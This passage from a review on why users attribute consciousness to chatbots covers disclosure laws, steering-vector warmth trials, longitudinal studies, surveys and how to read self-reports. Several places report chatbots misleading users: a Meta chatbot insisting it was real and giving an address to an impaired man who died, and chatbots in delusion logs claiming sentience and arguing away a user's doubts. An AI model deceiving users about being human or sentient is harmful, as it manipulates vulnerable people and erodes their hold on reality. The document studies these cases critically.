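In a far more extreme test, described by Caviola, Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine a video call in the year 2200 with a friendly colleague named Emma, who turns out to be an AI. Emma looks and behaves exactly like a human, and experts all agree that she has real feelings. Yet 70% of participants thought an ant had more of an inner life than Emma. Participants rated her only slightly higher when they imagined a year of regular contact with her or were told she was a digital copy of a human brain.

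If users' beliefs are scored by their distance from expert opinion, Emma's case shows a large error in the opposite direction from the one Suleyman fears. People may keep denying that machines have feelings even when experts disagree. But few people can tell from a paragraph about Emma how they would react to her, and some participants may not have accepted that the experts were right.

### What disclosure can correct

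Labelling a chatbot as "AI" corrects users' beliefs about whether they are talking to a person or an AI, but users still don't learn from the label whether the AI has feelings or why it is so warm. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told all their participants that they were using a language model, yet the humanlike versions still seemed more human to them. Because everyone was told, the experiment cannot show whether the effect would have been larger without disclosure.

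Showing users more of how a system works may help, but they can misread what they see. Swoopes and colleagues showed people ten different answers from GPT-4 to reveal its randomness, but this did not significantly change people's trust in the model or how human it seemed. One participant took the variety of answers as a sign that the model was "really knowledgeable". Others became more confident in the system when the answers agreed. Explaining why the answers varied might have worked better than showing the answers alone.

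Some people believe that a labelled chatbot is a person. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a 76-year-old New Jersey man, cognitively impaired after a stroke, who exchanged messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". The chat carried a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but the chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was real and gave him an address. He fell on his way to meet it and later died of his injuries. His case shows that a label can fail to prevent this belief when the chatbot contradicts it. Neither this case nor the experiments in this section can show how often that happens, because the experiments' published measures do not include whether participants thought a person was typing.

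Other documented cases concern beliefs about whether chatbots have minds. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. All of these users treated the chatbot as sentient. One wrote, "I believe your still as self aware as I am as a human". This user evidently knew that the chatbot was not human, so a reminder that it was an AI would have provided no new information.

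In all but one participant's logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, it was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. Such claims could strengthen delusions, although users who express romantic interest may also be inviting them. The participants already had serious problems, so these results don't conflict with the small average change in the harm game. A claim of sentience could have little effect on most people and a large effect on a few.

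### What the laws assume

Disclosure laws deal mainly with whether users know that a chatbot is not human. California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to give clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also, by default, repeat that notice and suggest a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation.

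Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers chatbots more broadly. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the article starts to apply.

These rules would help the customer who thinks "Maya" at her bank is an employee, if she sees the notice and believes it. They are less suited to someone like the man in New Jersey. Under both laws, whether a company must tell users they are talking to a machine depends on what a reasonable person would think, but a person with impaired cognition may misunderstand what is obvious to others. The rules do little for the student who apologised to her chatbot for hurting it, because she already knew it was a machine.

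Banks and Li question whether repeated reminders are worthwhile, suggesting that they could imply that the AI has no mind and so reduce the comfort some users get from a companion. Their experiment gives this little support because it tested a description that people read once, before a first conversation, and only two of the 46 participants regularly used an AI companion.

A notice about whether chatbots have minds would be harder to write, because nobody can truthfully promise that every future AI will lack consciousness. But a company can tell users that it chose the chatbot's warm manner, and that a language model can produce sentences about feelings whether or not it has any. Researchers could test whether such a notice reduces the effect of style on users' beliefs.

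### Crossing ability, style and disclosure

One experiment could test all three causes at two levels each, which makes eight groups. Everyone would see a label saying the chatbot is an AI. Half would also read the notice about its manner, half would get a warm chatbot rather than a plain one, and half would get a more able chatbot rather than a less able one. Afterwards, participants would rate how likely the chatbot is to have feelings, from 0 to 100.

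Researchers could vary ability by using the same model for both versions of the chatbot but giving the weaker one only the last message and turning off its reasoning. A second model could then rewrite every reply in the assigned style and at a similar length. People who did not know which version they were reading would check that both seemed equally warm. The rewriting would slow down both versions, so the researchers would have to make the delays equal.

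The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For a comparison of two groups:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 points and a gap of five points, the study needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25/5)², or about 390 people per group.

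A factorial design uses each participant's data to test the effects of ability, style and disclosure. To measure the effect of style, researchers compare everyone who had a warm chatbot with everyone who had a plain one, regardless of the chatbot's ability or the notice they saw. Each group needs about 390 people, so about 780 people in total are enough to test each of the three effects separately.

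Testing whether one cause changes the effect of another takes many more participants. Suppose warmth raises belief by eight points among people who see only the label, and by three among those who also read the notice. This five-point difference is called an interaction. Estimating it requires comparing four averages rather than two, each based on half as many people, so detecting it takes four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

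| What researchers want to detect | People in total | People in each of eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-point effect of one cause | about 780 | about 98 |
| A 5-point interaction between two causes | about 3,140 | about 390 |
| A 2.5-point interaction between two causes | about 12,540 | about 1,570 |

The last row matters most for disclosure. If warmth raises belief by five points and the notice halves this effect, the interaction is only 2.5 points. An experiment with 780 people could detect the effect of warmth but would probably miss the benefit of the notice, and researchers might wrongly conclude that disclosure doesn't work.

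Researchers could reduce these numbers by also asking about the same belief before the conversation. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones roughly halves the number of participants needed. The first question could draw attention to the chatbot's feelings, so it would be better to ask it a few days before the conversation, among questions on other subjects.

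The researchers should also ask participants how likely it is that a person wrote any of the messages. If 1% of 3,140 participants thought a person had, that would be about 31 people, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.35 percentage points. The researchers could also ask participants to describe the chatbot in their own words, as *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) did. That study combined such descriptions with the Godspeed questionnaire for 1,101 people who had talked to either a more or a less humanlike version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

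Even a design like this may be too small if one conversation hardly changes beliefs. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, belief that AI is conscious differed by less than one point between people who had a single conversation with a warm chatbot and those who had one with a cold chatbot. Researchers would need about 9,800 people per group to detect a one-point gap. Following fewer people through many conversations may be more practical if the effect grows with exposure.

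## Beliefs over weeks of use and over years of surveys

A single conversation with a chatbot hardly changes what people believe about AI in general. Several research teams have therefore run trials that followed users for three to five weeks, and others have asked the public similar questions in surveys over several years. The trials can show what caused a change, but only over weeks. The surveys cover years in which chatbots improved a great deal, but so much else changed that the cause of any trend is hard to identify.

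### Setting the strength of a chatbot's style

Kirk and colleagues needed chatbots that differed in warmth and little else, so they used a steering vector. To train it, they had three language models write conversations with two possible replies from the assistant. In one, the assistant sought a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, expressing emotion or claiming experiences of its own, while in the other it was formal and distant. The final training set contained 15,896 pairs of replies.

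A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The team searched for a single list of numbers, v, that would make the relationship-seeking reply more probable when added to the activations at one layer, and the distant reply more probable when subtracted. During the trial, the software applied this change throughout every conversation:

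new activations = original activations + λ × v

The multiplier λ sets the strength of the style. The model behaves normally at λ = 0, is warmest and most relationship-seeking at +1, and is coldest and most relationship-avoiding at −1. There were also two half-strength versions, at +0.5 and −0.5, for a total of five. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different settings. Their ratings of the chatbot's warmth and sociability rose linearly with λ, while their ratings of its coherence hardly changed.

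Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. The team simulated users who asked the chatbot, partway through a conversation, to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models with only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point style scale. The steered model, at a steering strength somewhat above the trial's maximum, shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered version also changed its style when asked, so the main comparison is between the two warm versions and the two cold ones.

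### Four weeks of conversations

The main trial ran in the spring of 2025. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the end, and dropout did not differ between the versions. The team also randomly assigned whether people talked about their emotional lives or about British politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier sessions. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one session with the chatbot, and about 87% answered a follow-up survey a month later.

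| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold versions | When they answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants seem conscious | 11.01 | once, after four weeks of conversations |
| AI assistants are conscious (five questions pooled) | 4.93 | once, after four weeks of conversations |
| AI assistants are conscious (five questions pooled) | 0.88, not significant | once, about a month after a single session |
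| This AI is more like a friend than a tool | 14.48 | every week for four weeks |

The single-session result does not rule out a small effect. Its p value of 0.403 implies a margin of error of about two points, so the real gap a month later could have been as large as three points. That gap was probably still smaller than the one after four weeks of conversations, because the two estimates differ by about four points, more than twice the standard error of that difference.

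The comparison has two weaknesses. People in the two studies came from the same pool, but the team did not randomly assign them between the studies. The two groups also answered at different times. Asking the four-week group again a month after their last conversation would show how much of their 4.93-point gap lasted.

Nobody answered these questions before the trial, so the 4.93 points also do not show whether a month of chatbot use by itself raises or lowers belief. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same questions at the start and include a third group that used no chatbot.

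Belief that AI is conscious rose in a straight line from the coldest version to the warmest, while the impression of consciousness followed a curve. Liking and attachment were highest at λ = 0.5 and lower with the warmest version. So toning down a chatbot that users find too gushing might make it more likeable, and would probably also slightly reduce the number of people who come to think it is conscious.

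The memory condition is especially relevant because memory is an ability, and randomised evidence that an ability makes AI seem more conscious is rare. People whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions rated AI assistants 4.53 points higher for seeming conscious than people whose chatbot did not. Talking about emotional topics rather than politics raised the same rating by 5.42 points. However, memory is only one ability, and the chatbot had instructions to use what it remembered. A chatbot that asks after a user's mother also comes across as warm, so this comparison may not completely separate ability from style.

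### What a single measurement can't show

The team asked about consciousness only once, so the trial can't show how the 4.93-point gap developed. It might have grown steadily and still been growing in the fourth week, appeared in the first few days and stayed the same, or peaked in the second week and then shrunk as the novelty wore off. If it grew steadily, someone who has used a companion app for two years might now have beliefs far from those of a new user. But if it appeared early and then stopped growing, a month's trial has already found most of the effect.

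Participants rated the chatbot as a tool or a friend every Friday. The gap in ratings between the warm and cold versions was already there at the end of the first week and did not change significantly afterwards. People seem to have decided what kind of partner they had within about five conversations, and fifteen more made little difference. Beliefs about consciousness might develop in the same way, but they concern AI in general, and people may take longer to generalise from one chatbot to all of them.

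Other weekly ratings did change. Participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, but their sadness at finishing the week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Because one response to the chatbot stayed level over the four weeks while another fell and a third rose, measuring only one of them would not show the effect of exposure on the others.

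At the end, the team told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. Although they were not paid for the extra time, 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies a single-session rate of about 28%. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between the warm and cold versions, although the warm ones had produced more belief in conscious AI. Saying goodbye may have more to do with courtesy or habit than with beliefs about the machine's mind.

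Asking people the same question repeatedly might affect their answers. To track how belief develops without doing this, researchers could randomly divide participants into five groups and ask each group about consciousness once, each at a different time: before the first conversation, or after one, two, three or four weeks. With about 1,800 participants, each group would have about 360 people, or about 180 for each style. That is too few to detect a five-point gap reliably in any one week, but researchers could use all five groups together to see whether the gap was widening.

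### How fast style is changing outside the trial

The trial covers a wide range of warmth, and commercial chatbots fall within it. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models for relationship-seeking, based on each model's answers to 100 prompts. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as the trial's chatbot would be at λ = 0.28, a little over halfway from its normal manner to the setting that people found most engaging.

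These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the change in style might matter. In the team's tests, raising λ by 1 raised the relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points, so a year's change among commercial models is equivalent to raising λ by about 0.4. The warm versions were on average 1.5 units of λ above the cold ones and produced 4.93 points more belief, or about 3.3 points per unit. So:

0.4 × 3.3 ≈ 1.3 points of belief per year

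This estimate assumes that people use the new models about as much as participants used theirs, that the models differ only in warmth, that the effect is the same outside Britain, and that it neither grows nor fades after four weeks. It is still a useful guide to the size of the effect. A change of 1.3 points out of 100 would be very hard to detect in an ordinary opinion survey. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 5,800 people in each of two yearly surveys for an 80% chance of detecting it.

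### Other trials lasting several weeks

Three other trials of similar length measured beliefs in some form, and all of them show how hard it is to draw conclusions about erosion from a month of use.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 Americans to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of the 155 who finished, 78 were in the Replika group. On days 7, 14 and 21, they answered 22 questions about whether Replika could feel pain, fear or love, whether it could plan and remember, whether it was conscious of itself and of them, and how human it seemed.

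Three measurements could show whether such attributions grow or fade, but Guingrich and Graziano tested how people's scores related to their personality and social needs, not whether the scores changed from week to week. They also averaged all 22 answers into one score, which could have risen simply because users correctly noticed that Replika remembers things.

People who said on the first day that they wanted company or support attributed more human qualities to Replika in the following weeks. The correlation was 0.40 overall and about as strong on day 7 as on day 21. Loneliness, measured with a standard questionnaire, had almost no correlation with these scores (0.03). This partly supports the theory that people see minds in machines because they want social contact, and it suggests that wanting contact at the time matters more than feeling isolated in general. But with 78 people, the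 margin of error on each correlation is about 0.2, so a modest link with loneliness remains possible.

In an exploratory analysis, people who already thought that AI had agency or consciousness gave Replika higher scores later. Some of the differences between users at the end of a trial therefore existed before it began, which is a good reason to ask about beliefs on the first day.

The word-game group answered the same 22 questions about their games, and some of them attributed mental states to a crossword or a word puzzle. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that these players may have thought of the game as an opponent. Probably few of them thought a crossword could feel pain, so a score above the minimum may partly reflect how people use rating scales, or a playful way of thinking. Researchers could subtract the word-game scores to allow for this.

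A second trial, reported in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), ran for five weeks in the summer of 2024. It asked 89 people to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day on personal and emotional matters, while a comparison group of 60 used AI and the internet as usual. Every week, both groups rated how far they agreed that the AI "behaved and talked like a human".

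These ratings rose by a statistically significant 23% among the active users, but they also rose by 8% among people who had carried on as usual. The difference was about 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21, so it could easily have been chance. Without a comparison group, researchers would have concluded that regular use makes AI seem more human. The active users did come to see the AI as significantly more empathetic than the comparison group did, by about 26 percentage points.

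These percentages need care because they depend on the starting score. On a five-point scale, a rise from 1 to 2 is 100%, while a rise from 4 to 5 is only 25%, though both are one step. After adjusting for answers at the start, active users rated the AI's empathy about half a point higher than the comparison group did. But active users were rating their assigned chatbot, while the comparison group was rating AI in general.

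Chandra and colleagues also tested whether the gap between the groups kept widening after the first survey, and they found no significant widening on any measure. This is consistent with the tool-or-friend ratings in the British trial, where the difference had appeared by the end of the first week. Together, the two results make an early change followed by a plateau plausible, but they don't establish it, because Chandra and colleagues' test included only 149 people and could have missed a slow increase.

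The third trial is larger but provides less evidence about beliefs. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. An early version of the paper reported several differences between the voices and topics, but the revised version reported no significant effects of either.

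At the end of the four weeks, the team asked participants whether the chatbot was affected by their emotions and shared them, which is close to asking whether it has feelings. People who thought so tended to be slightly more dependent on it. Because the team asked only at the end, the belief could have caused the dependence, or the dependence could have made the belief attractive. The result might also apply only to people willing to finish the trial. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) completed it and met its conditions, and people who found the chatbot lifeless may have been more likely to drop out.

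Fang and colleagues also had no group that avoided chatbots. They point out that the holidays or the season could have caused the small falls in loneliness and in time spent with others during their trial. Similarly, if a new model was in the news during a month-long study, the coverage could have caused any change in users' beliefs.

### Users who developed delusions

The average change in belief in these trials is small, but a few users change far more. The 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* supplied 391,562 messages, and some had used their chatbots for more than two years. Their conversations show how beliefs developed over much longer periods than any of the trials covered.

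One person used a chatbot to write a screenplay, had it play one of the characters, and fell in love with it after it produced love letters. Another began to doubt that the chatbot was sentient and showed it articles and other people's accounts suggesting it was not. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress. In cases like this, longer use can remove the user's chance to learn that a belief is wrong, because the chatbot argues against the evidence they find.

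The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, identify them. By its count, 21.2% of the chatbots' messages implied that the chatbot was sentient or had feelings. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, the chatbot was 2.3 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within its next three messages. The user and the chatbot may have encouraged each other, but a topic that comes up in one message is also likely to come up in the next few, whoever raised it.

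The percentages are approximate. The researchers checked a sample of 560 of the model's labels by hand and agreed with 78% of them. Most of the errors were false positives, and the researchers confirmed only 61% of the model's positive labels. The real share of messages implying sentience could therefore be well below 21.2%, although accuracy varied by type of message.

More importantly, the study cannot show how often chatbots have this effect. The participants had reported psychological harm, many came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so it is much less surprising than it sounds that all of them treated the chatbot as sentient. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 20 of them develop the delusion that it is sentient. A study of those 20 would find the belief in 100% of its sample. It would find the same if 20,000 people had developed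 the delusion and 20 of them had come forward.

These logs also contain no comparison users, such as people who had equally long and affectionate conversations without losing touch with reality. The people in the study may have been vulnerable beforehand, and about four-fifths of the messages whose model could be identified came from conversations with GPT-4o. The logs do show that false beliefs about a chatbot's mind can become extreme and persist through months of use. A few such people would be hard to detect in a trial that reports only averages, because five people moving from 0 to 100 would raise the average of 2,000 people by a quarter of a point.

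### Surveys repeated over several years

Public surveys cover the years when chatbots changed most. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, began its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. The institute questioned 1,232 US adults that year and ran two more surveys in 2023, bringing the total to 3,500 people. It measured mind perception by asking how far AI can think analytically, be rational, experience emotions and have feelings, and found that mind perception rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. In 2023, about one in five people said that some AI systems were already sentient.

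Half of those questions are about thinking, which chatbots had become better at, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people had become less accurate. A rise in the ratings for emotions and feelings would be better evidence that they had, though not proof.

Cheng and colleagues studied the same question through the metaphors Americans choose for AI. They collected 11,790 answers over about a year, starting in 2023, and scored how humanlike each one was with AnthroScore, which is based on whether "he" or "she" fits a sentence better than "it". The average score rose by 34%, and the metaphors also became warmer.

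The 34% rise is in the average AnthroScore, not in the number of people who think AI is human. AnthroScore is a logarithm, so the meaning of a percentage change depends on the starting point. A 34% rise from 0.5 to 0.67 would mean that human pronouns went from 1.6 times as likely as "it" to almost twice as likely, while a 34% rise from 2 to 2.68 would mean that they went from about 7 times as likely to nearly 15 times. A person who used to call AI "a search engine" and now calls it "an assistant" may also just be describing what it can now do.

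Other figures do not fit a simple upward trend. Colombatto and colleagues found somewhat lower consciousness ratings for ChatGPT in 2024 than in 2023. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2025 global survey in which about a third of people said that an AI had at some point seemed conscious to them. Because the question covers any past experience, that share will tend to grow as people have more conversations, even if no single conversation becomes more convincing. The question also measures the impression of consciousness rather than belief in it, and in the four-week trial style affected belief only half as strongly as it affected the impression.

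### Why a trend doesn't identify its cause

Suppose, however, that surveys did show a clear rise in the belief that AI has feelings. At least five things could have produced it:

change in answers = effect of ability + effect of style + effect of wider use + effect of publicity + effect of changed meanings

A survey measures only the total on the left. All five causes on the right were changing over the same years, and many different combinations of them would give the same total. More frequent surveys would not solve this, because each new survey adds another total and another set of unknown effects.

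The average belief that AI has feelings can rise between surveys because more people use chatbots, even if the chatbots have not changed. Suppose people who have never used a chatbot put the chance that AI has feelings at 15% on average, and using one for a while raises this to 30%, however capable the chatbot is. If the share of people who use chatbots grows from 20% to 50%, the population average rises from 18% to 22.5%. Someone comparing the two surveys with a graph of AI progress would see both rising and might wrongly conclude that more capable chatbots are more misleading.

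Surveying only users creates the opposite problem. The first people to try a new chatbot may be enthusiasts who already see a mind in it. If they average 30% and an equal number of sceptics who average 15% then join them, the users' average falls to 22.5%, which could look like learning even though nobody has changed their mind.

Publicity can change the beliefs of people who have never used a chatbot. In June 2022, between the first and second AIMS surveys, newspapers around the world reported that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Someone who read those reports might have given a different answer in 2023 just because of the news. News coverage also tends to increase when a more capable model comes out, so its effect is particularly hard to separate from the effect of the model's ability.

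The meanings of words in a survey can also change. In 2021, a person asked whether "AI" has feelings might have thought of a voice assistant or a film robot, but by 2023 she probably thought of ChatGPT. "Sentient" may also have taken on a looser meaning as more people used it in conversation. The survey would then lack measurement invariance, so a change in the answers would not show that beliefs had changed.

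Researchers could remove some of these explanations by showing people the same chatbot conversations in every survey. They might use one exchange with ELIZA and one with a 2023 model, and ask how likely it is that each program has feelings. If people rated these conversations higher in 2028 than in 2026, the chatbots' ability and style could not explain the rise, so the cause would have to be publicity, experience or a change in the meaning of "feelings". If ratings of the old conversations stayed level while ratings of current chatbots rose, the cause would more likely be something about the newer chatbots.

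Interviewing the same people in each survey would help account for wider chatbot use. Researchers could compare people who started using chatbots between two surveys with those who did not, using each person's earlier answers as a baseline. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial because people choose whether to start, but it would at least keep researchers from mistaking a change in who uses chatbots for a change in what users believe.

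Even together, these methods would not separate the effects of ability and style, because each year's chatbots differ from the last in both. To separate them, researchers would also have to show people new conversations, including some in which a capable model's answers had been rewritten in an older model's style. Including this comparison in a yearly survey would let researchers track the trend and run a randomised test of one of its causes.

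## Do users' answers report what they believe?

In the first of two studies, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes between August and October 2024. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. They discussed everyday subjects such as food, and the chatbot had instructions not to claim to have a body or emotions. Afterwards, 75% gave it one of the two highest ratings on a five-point scale for being conscious. If those ratings report beliefs, three-quarters of the participants thought the chatbot was conscious.

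The team also asked people to describe anything that had made them feel they were, or were not, talking to a human. Hardly anyone brought up consciousness.

| Attribute | Gave one of the two highest marks | Mentioned it in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathetic | 78% | 5.5% |
| Conscious | 75% | under 0.5% |

People wrote mostly about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (22.5%).

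The ratings may still have been sincere, because the team asked what had made the chatbot seem human, not what people thought it was. Someone who thought the chatbot was conscious because it answered fluently would naturally write about its fluency. The count of answers mentioning consciousness is also rough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the answers into 38 categories, and two researchers who sorted a sample of 100 by hand agreed only weakly, with an average score of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But even if the model missed nine out of ten mentions, the true share would be under 5%. Most people apparently weren't thinking about consciousness until the questionnaire raised it, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the question may have prompted them to agree.

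### A definition and a "not sure" option

Far fewer people say that AI is sentient when researchers define the word and let them answer "not sure". *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 results of the AIMS survey of US adults. Every page that used the word "sentience" defined it as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". When asked whether any existing robots or AIs were sentient, 18.8% of respondents said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure.

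The format of the question can't explain the whole difference between 75% and 19%. Participants in the ten-country study had just talked to a chatbot and rated only that one. The Americans considered all existing AIs, which should have made it easier to say yes. The questions' wording also differed, and something could be conscious without feeling happiness or suffering. Researchers need to ask the same people both kinds of question to isolate the effect of format.

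The AIMS survey comes close to doing this. The same 2023 respondents also rated how far AIs have feelings, from 0 to 100, and averaged 36.5. That looks like twice as much belief as 18.8%, but the two results nearly agree. Counting each "yes" as 100, each "not sure" as 50 and each "no" as 0, the average answer to the sentience question is:

(0.188 × 100) + (0.390 × 50) + (0.422 × 0) = 38.3

A journalist could truthfully report either that a fifth of Americans think some AI is sentient or that the average American is more than a third of the way to thinking so. About half of the second figure comes from undecided people. If the scale has no "not sure" option, they may choose a number near the middle, and researchers can't distinguish them from people who think AI has feelings to a moderate degree.

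Question format also affects whether beliefs seem to be changing. Between 2021 and 2023, the average rating for having feelings rose by 2.8 points, a little over twice its standard error. Over the same period, answers to the sentience question did not change significantly, nor did answers to four questions on a 0–10 scale about whether machines have emotions, intentions, consciousness or minds of their own.

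### What a high rating might mean

Suppose a man rates a chatbot 4 out of 5 for being conscious. He may literally believe that it has experiences. He may be using the word loosely to mean that the chatbot keeps track of the conversation, much as people say that a phone "knows" where they are. He may be pretending, and answering about the character he has been chatting with. Or he may be giving the answer he thinks is expected.

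Comșa describes a view on which language about consciousness is fundamentally social, so people may count AI models as fellow "thinkers" simply because the models take part in human conversation. On that view, the man can call the chatbot conscious without being careless or making any claim about hidden experiences.

Peters divides these possibilities more finely, into ten attitudes. Some people may say that a chatbot is conscious to show loyalty to a group, such as an online community of Replika users. He compares them to US conservatives who told pollsters that Barack Obama was the antichrist but showed none of the panic that really believing it would presumably cause. Others may accept the claim as a precaution, treating a chatbot as conscious without judging that it is. Still others may be in between, sincerely saying that chatbots are conscious but linking them with words such as "unaware"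 in tests of quick associations.

People with different attitudes could all give the same answer. Peters points out that researchers studying whether people attribute consciousness to AI have relied on self-reports, so their results don't show how many people hold each attitude.

### Chatbots as characters

Clark and Fischer (2023) developed the pretence reading in detail in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*. A depiction represents something by looking, sounding or feeling like it, as a statue, a puppet or an actor does. A visitor who points at Michelangelo's *David* can truthfully say "That is marble from Carrara", "That is a statue" or "That is David, about to fight Goliath". She isn't confused, because the first statement is about the material, the second about the depiction and the third about the person depicted. Clark and Fischer argue that people think about a social robot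 in the same three ways: as machinery, as a figure that represents a character, and as that character.

On this account, voice assistants such as Siri are depictions too, so it extends naturally to chatbots. A chatbot is software on a server that produces words on a screen, and those words present a helpful character. "Is it conscious?" could be about the software or the character. If a user has the character in mind, "yes" may be correct, just as it is correct to say that Hamlet is unhappy.

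The account explains several things that would otherwise look irrational:

- **People switch views within seconds.** A robot serving drinks in Denmark said "Cheers!" to a woman, who raised her glass and replied, although it had no arms to raise one. She then talked to her companions in Danish in front of it, which would have been rude if it were a person.
- **People differ in whether they play along.** About half the people who typed messages to a robot receptionist at a university greeted it first. They were also politer and told it more about themselves, while the others treated it as an information kiosk. If social responses to machines were wholly automatic, people would not differ this much.
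- **People have real feelings about things they know are artificial.** Owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo described it in an online forum as a friend or part of the family, but 75% of their posts also used words such as "toy" or "battery". Film audiences likewise cry over a character's dead daughter without thinking that the actress has lost a child.
- **People give answers that seem to conflict.** After 90 children and teenagers had spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie, 60% said it had feelings and 89% said a person could sell it. At least 49% must have said both. If they had the character in mind for the first question and the machine for the second, they did not contradict themselves.

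In *On depicting social agents*, a reply to their critics, Clark and Fischer (2023) apply the same idea to rating scales. The 2007 mind perception survey called the robot Kismet "he" and described him as delivering his own social signals. Clark and Fischer argue that respondents therefore rated the character and would have given different answers about Kismet's machinery. They think other ratings are metaphorical. In one study, people rated how much a pillow that gives hugs has "a mind of its own". Clark and Fischer predict that the same people would say no if asked whether it really, actually or literally has one. They cite no experiment that tests this prediction, but one would be easy to run.

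Eng, Chi and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, object that people distinguish depiction from reality only from a distance. Visitors to a haunted house will say beforehand that the werewolves are actors, but they still scream when one chases them. Eng and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told people to switch off a robotic cat, which would erase its memories and personality. The cat begged them not to, and some people argued with it and apologised. In another, people went along with a robot that misjudged the length of a line.

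Clark and Fischer reply that they expect real emotions and real actions from anyone absorbed in a depiction. Clark himself sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. This is a good answer to the evidence about the cat, because someone can apologise to a character without thinking that the machine suffers. But it also makes their account hard to test, because almost anything a person does during an interaction would fit it. The haunted house example supports Clark and Fischer more than Eng and colleagues, because visitors also deny afterwards that the werewolves were real. Still, it suggests that users' answers about a chatbot's mind could depend on whether researchers ask during the conversation or later.

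A more serious difficulty is that pretence may turn into belief more easily as chatbots' abilities grow. In *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, Carroll (2023) argues that interactive depictions blur the line between the character and the object that depicts it. A chatbot playing a translator really translates, whereas an actor in the same role may know no foreign languages. Clark and Fischer accept that depicted characters can do real things, such as kick a real ball, but users then have no obvious way to tell the machine's real abilities from the fiction. A user whose chatbot really remembers her mother's operation may conclude that the chatbot was really worried about it too.

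Asking people directly whether they were pretending may not help. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that people may give incomplete or inaccurate accounts of how they think about a robot. For example, when researchers asked young visitors to the robot Robovie whether it was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not commit to either answer.

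### Tests that could separate the four readings

Each of the four readings predicts a different pattern of results across five tests. Asking people to explain their rating is the only test that could separate all four by itself, but that depends on how well people can describe their own thinking.

| Test | Literal belief | Loose use | Pretence | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how likely it is that the chatbot really has experiences | high | low | low | depends on which answer seems expected |
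| Pay for accurate answers | little change | falls if the researchers define the word | falls | falls |
| Ask people to explain their rating | they describe experiences | they describe attentiveness or skill | they describe the character | they give few reasons |
| Offer a costly way to spare the chatbot, in private and after the conversation | many accept | few accept | few accept | few accept |
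| Ask again weeks later, in a separate survey | similar answer | similar answer | lower | changes with the wording |

Asking for a probability is the easiest test to run, and it avoids confusing doubt with a low degree of consciousness, but on its own it doesn't rule out compliance. To check for it, researchers could ask half the participants how likely it is that the chatbot has experiences, and the other half how likely it is that it has none. Suppose the averages are 40% and 75%. These should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%, so participants tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. If that tendency is equally strong in both groups, it adds 7.5 points to each average, and the corrected average for the chatbot having experiences is 32.5%.

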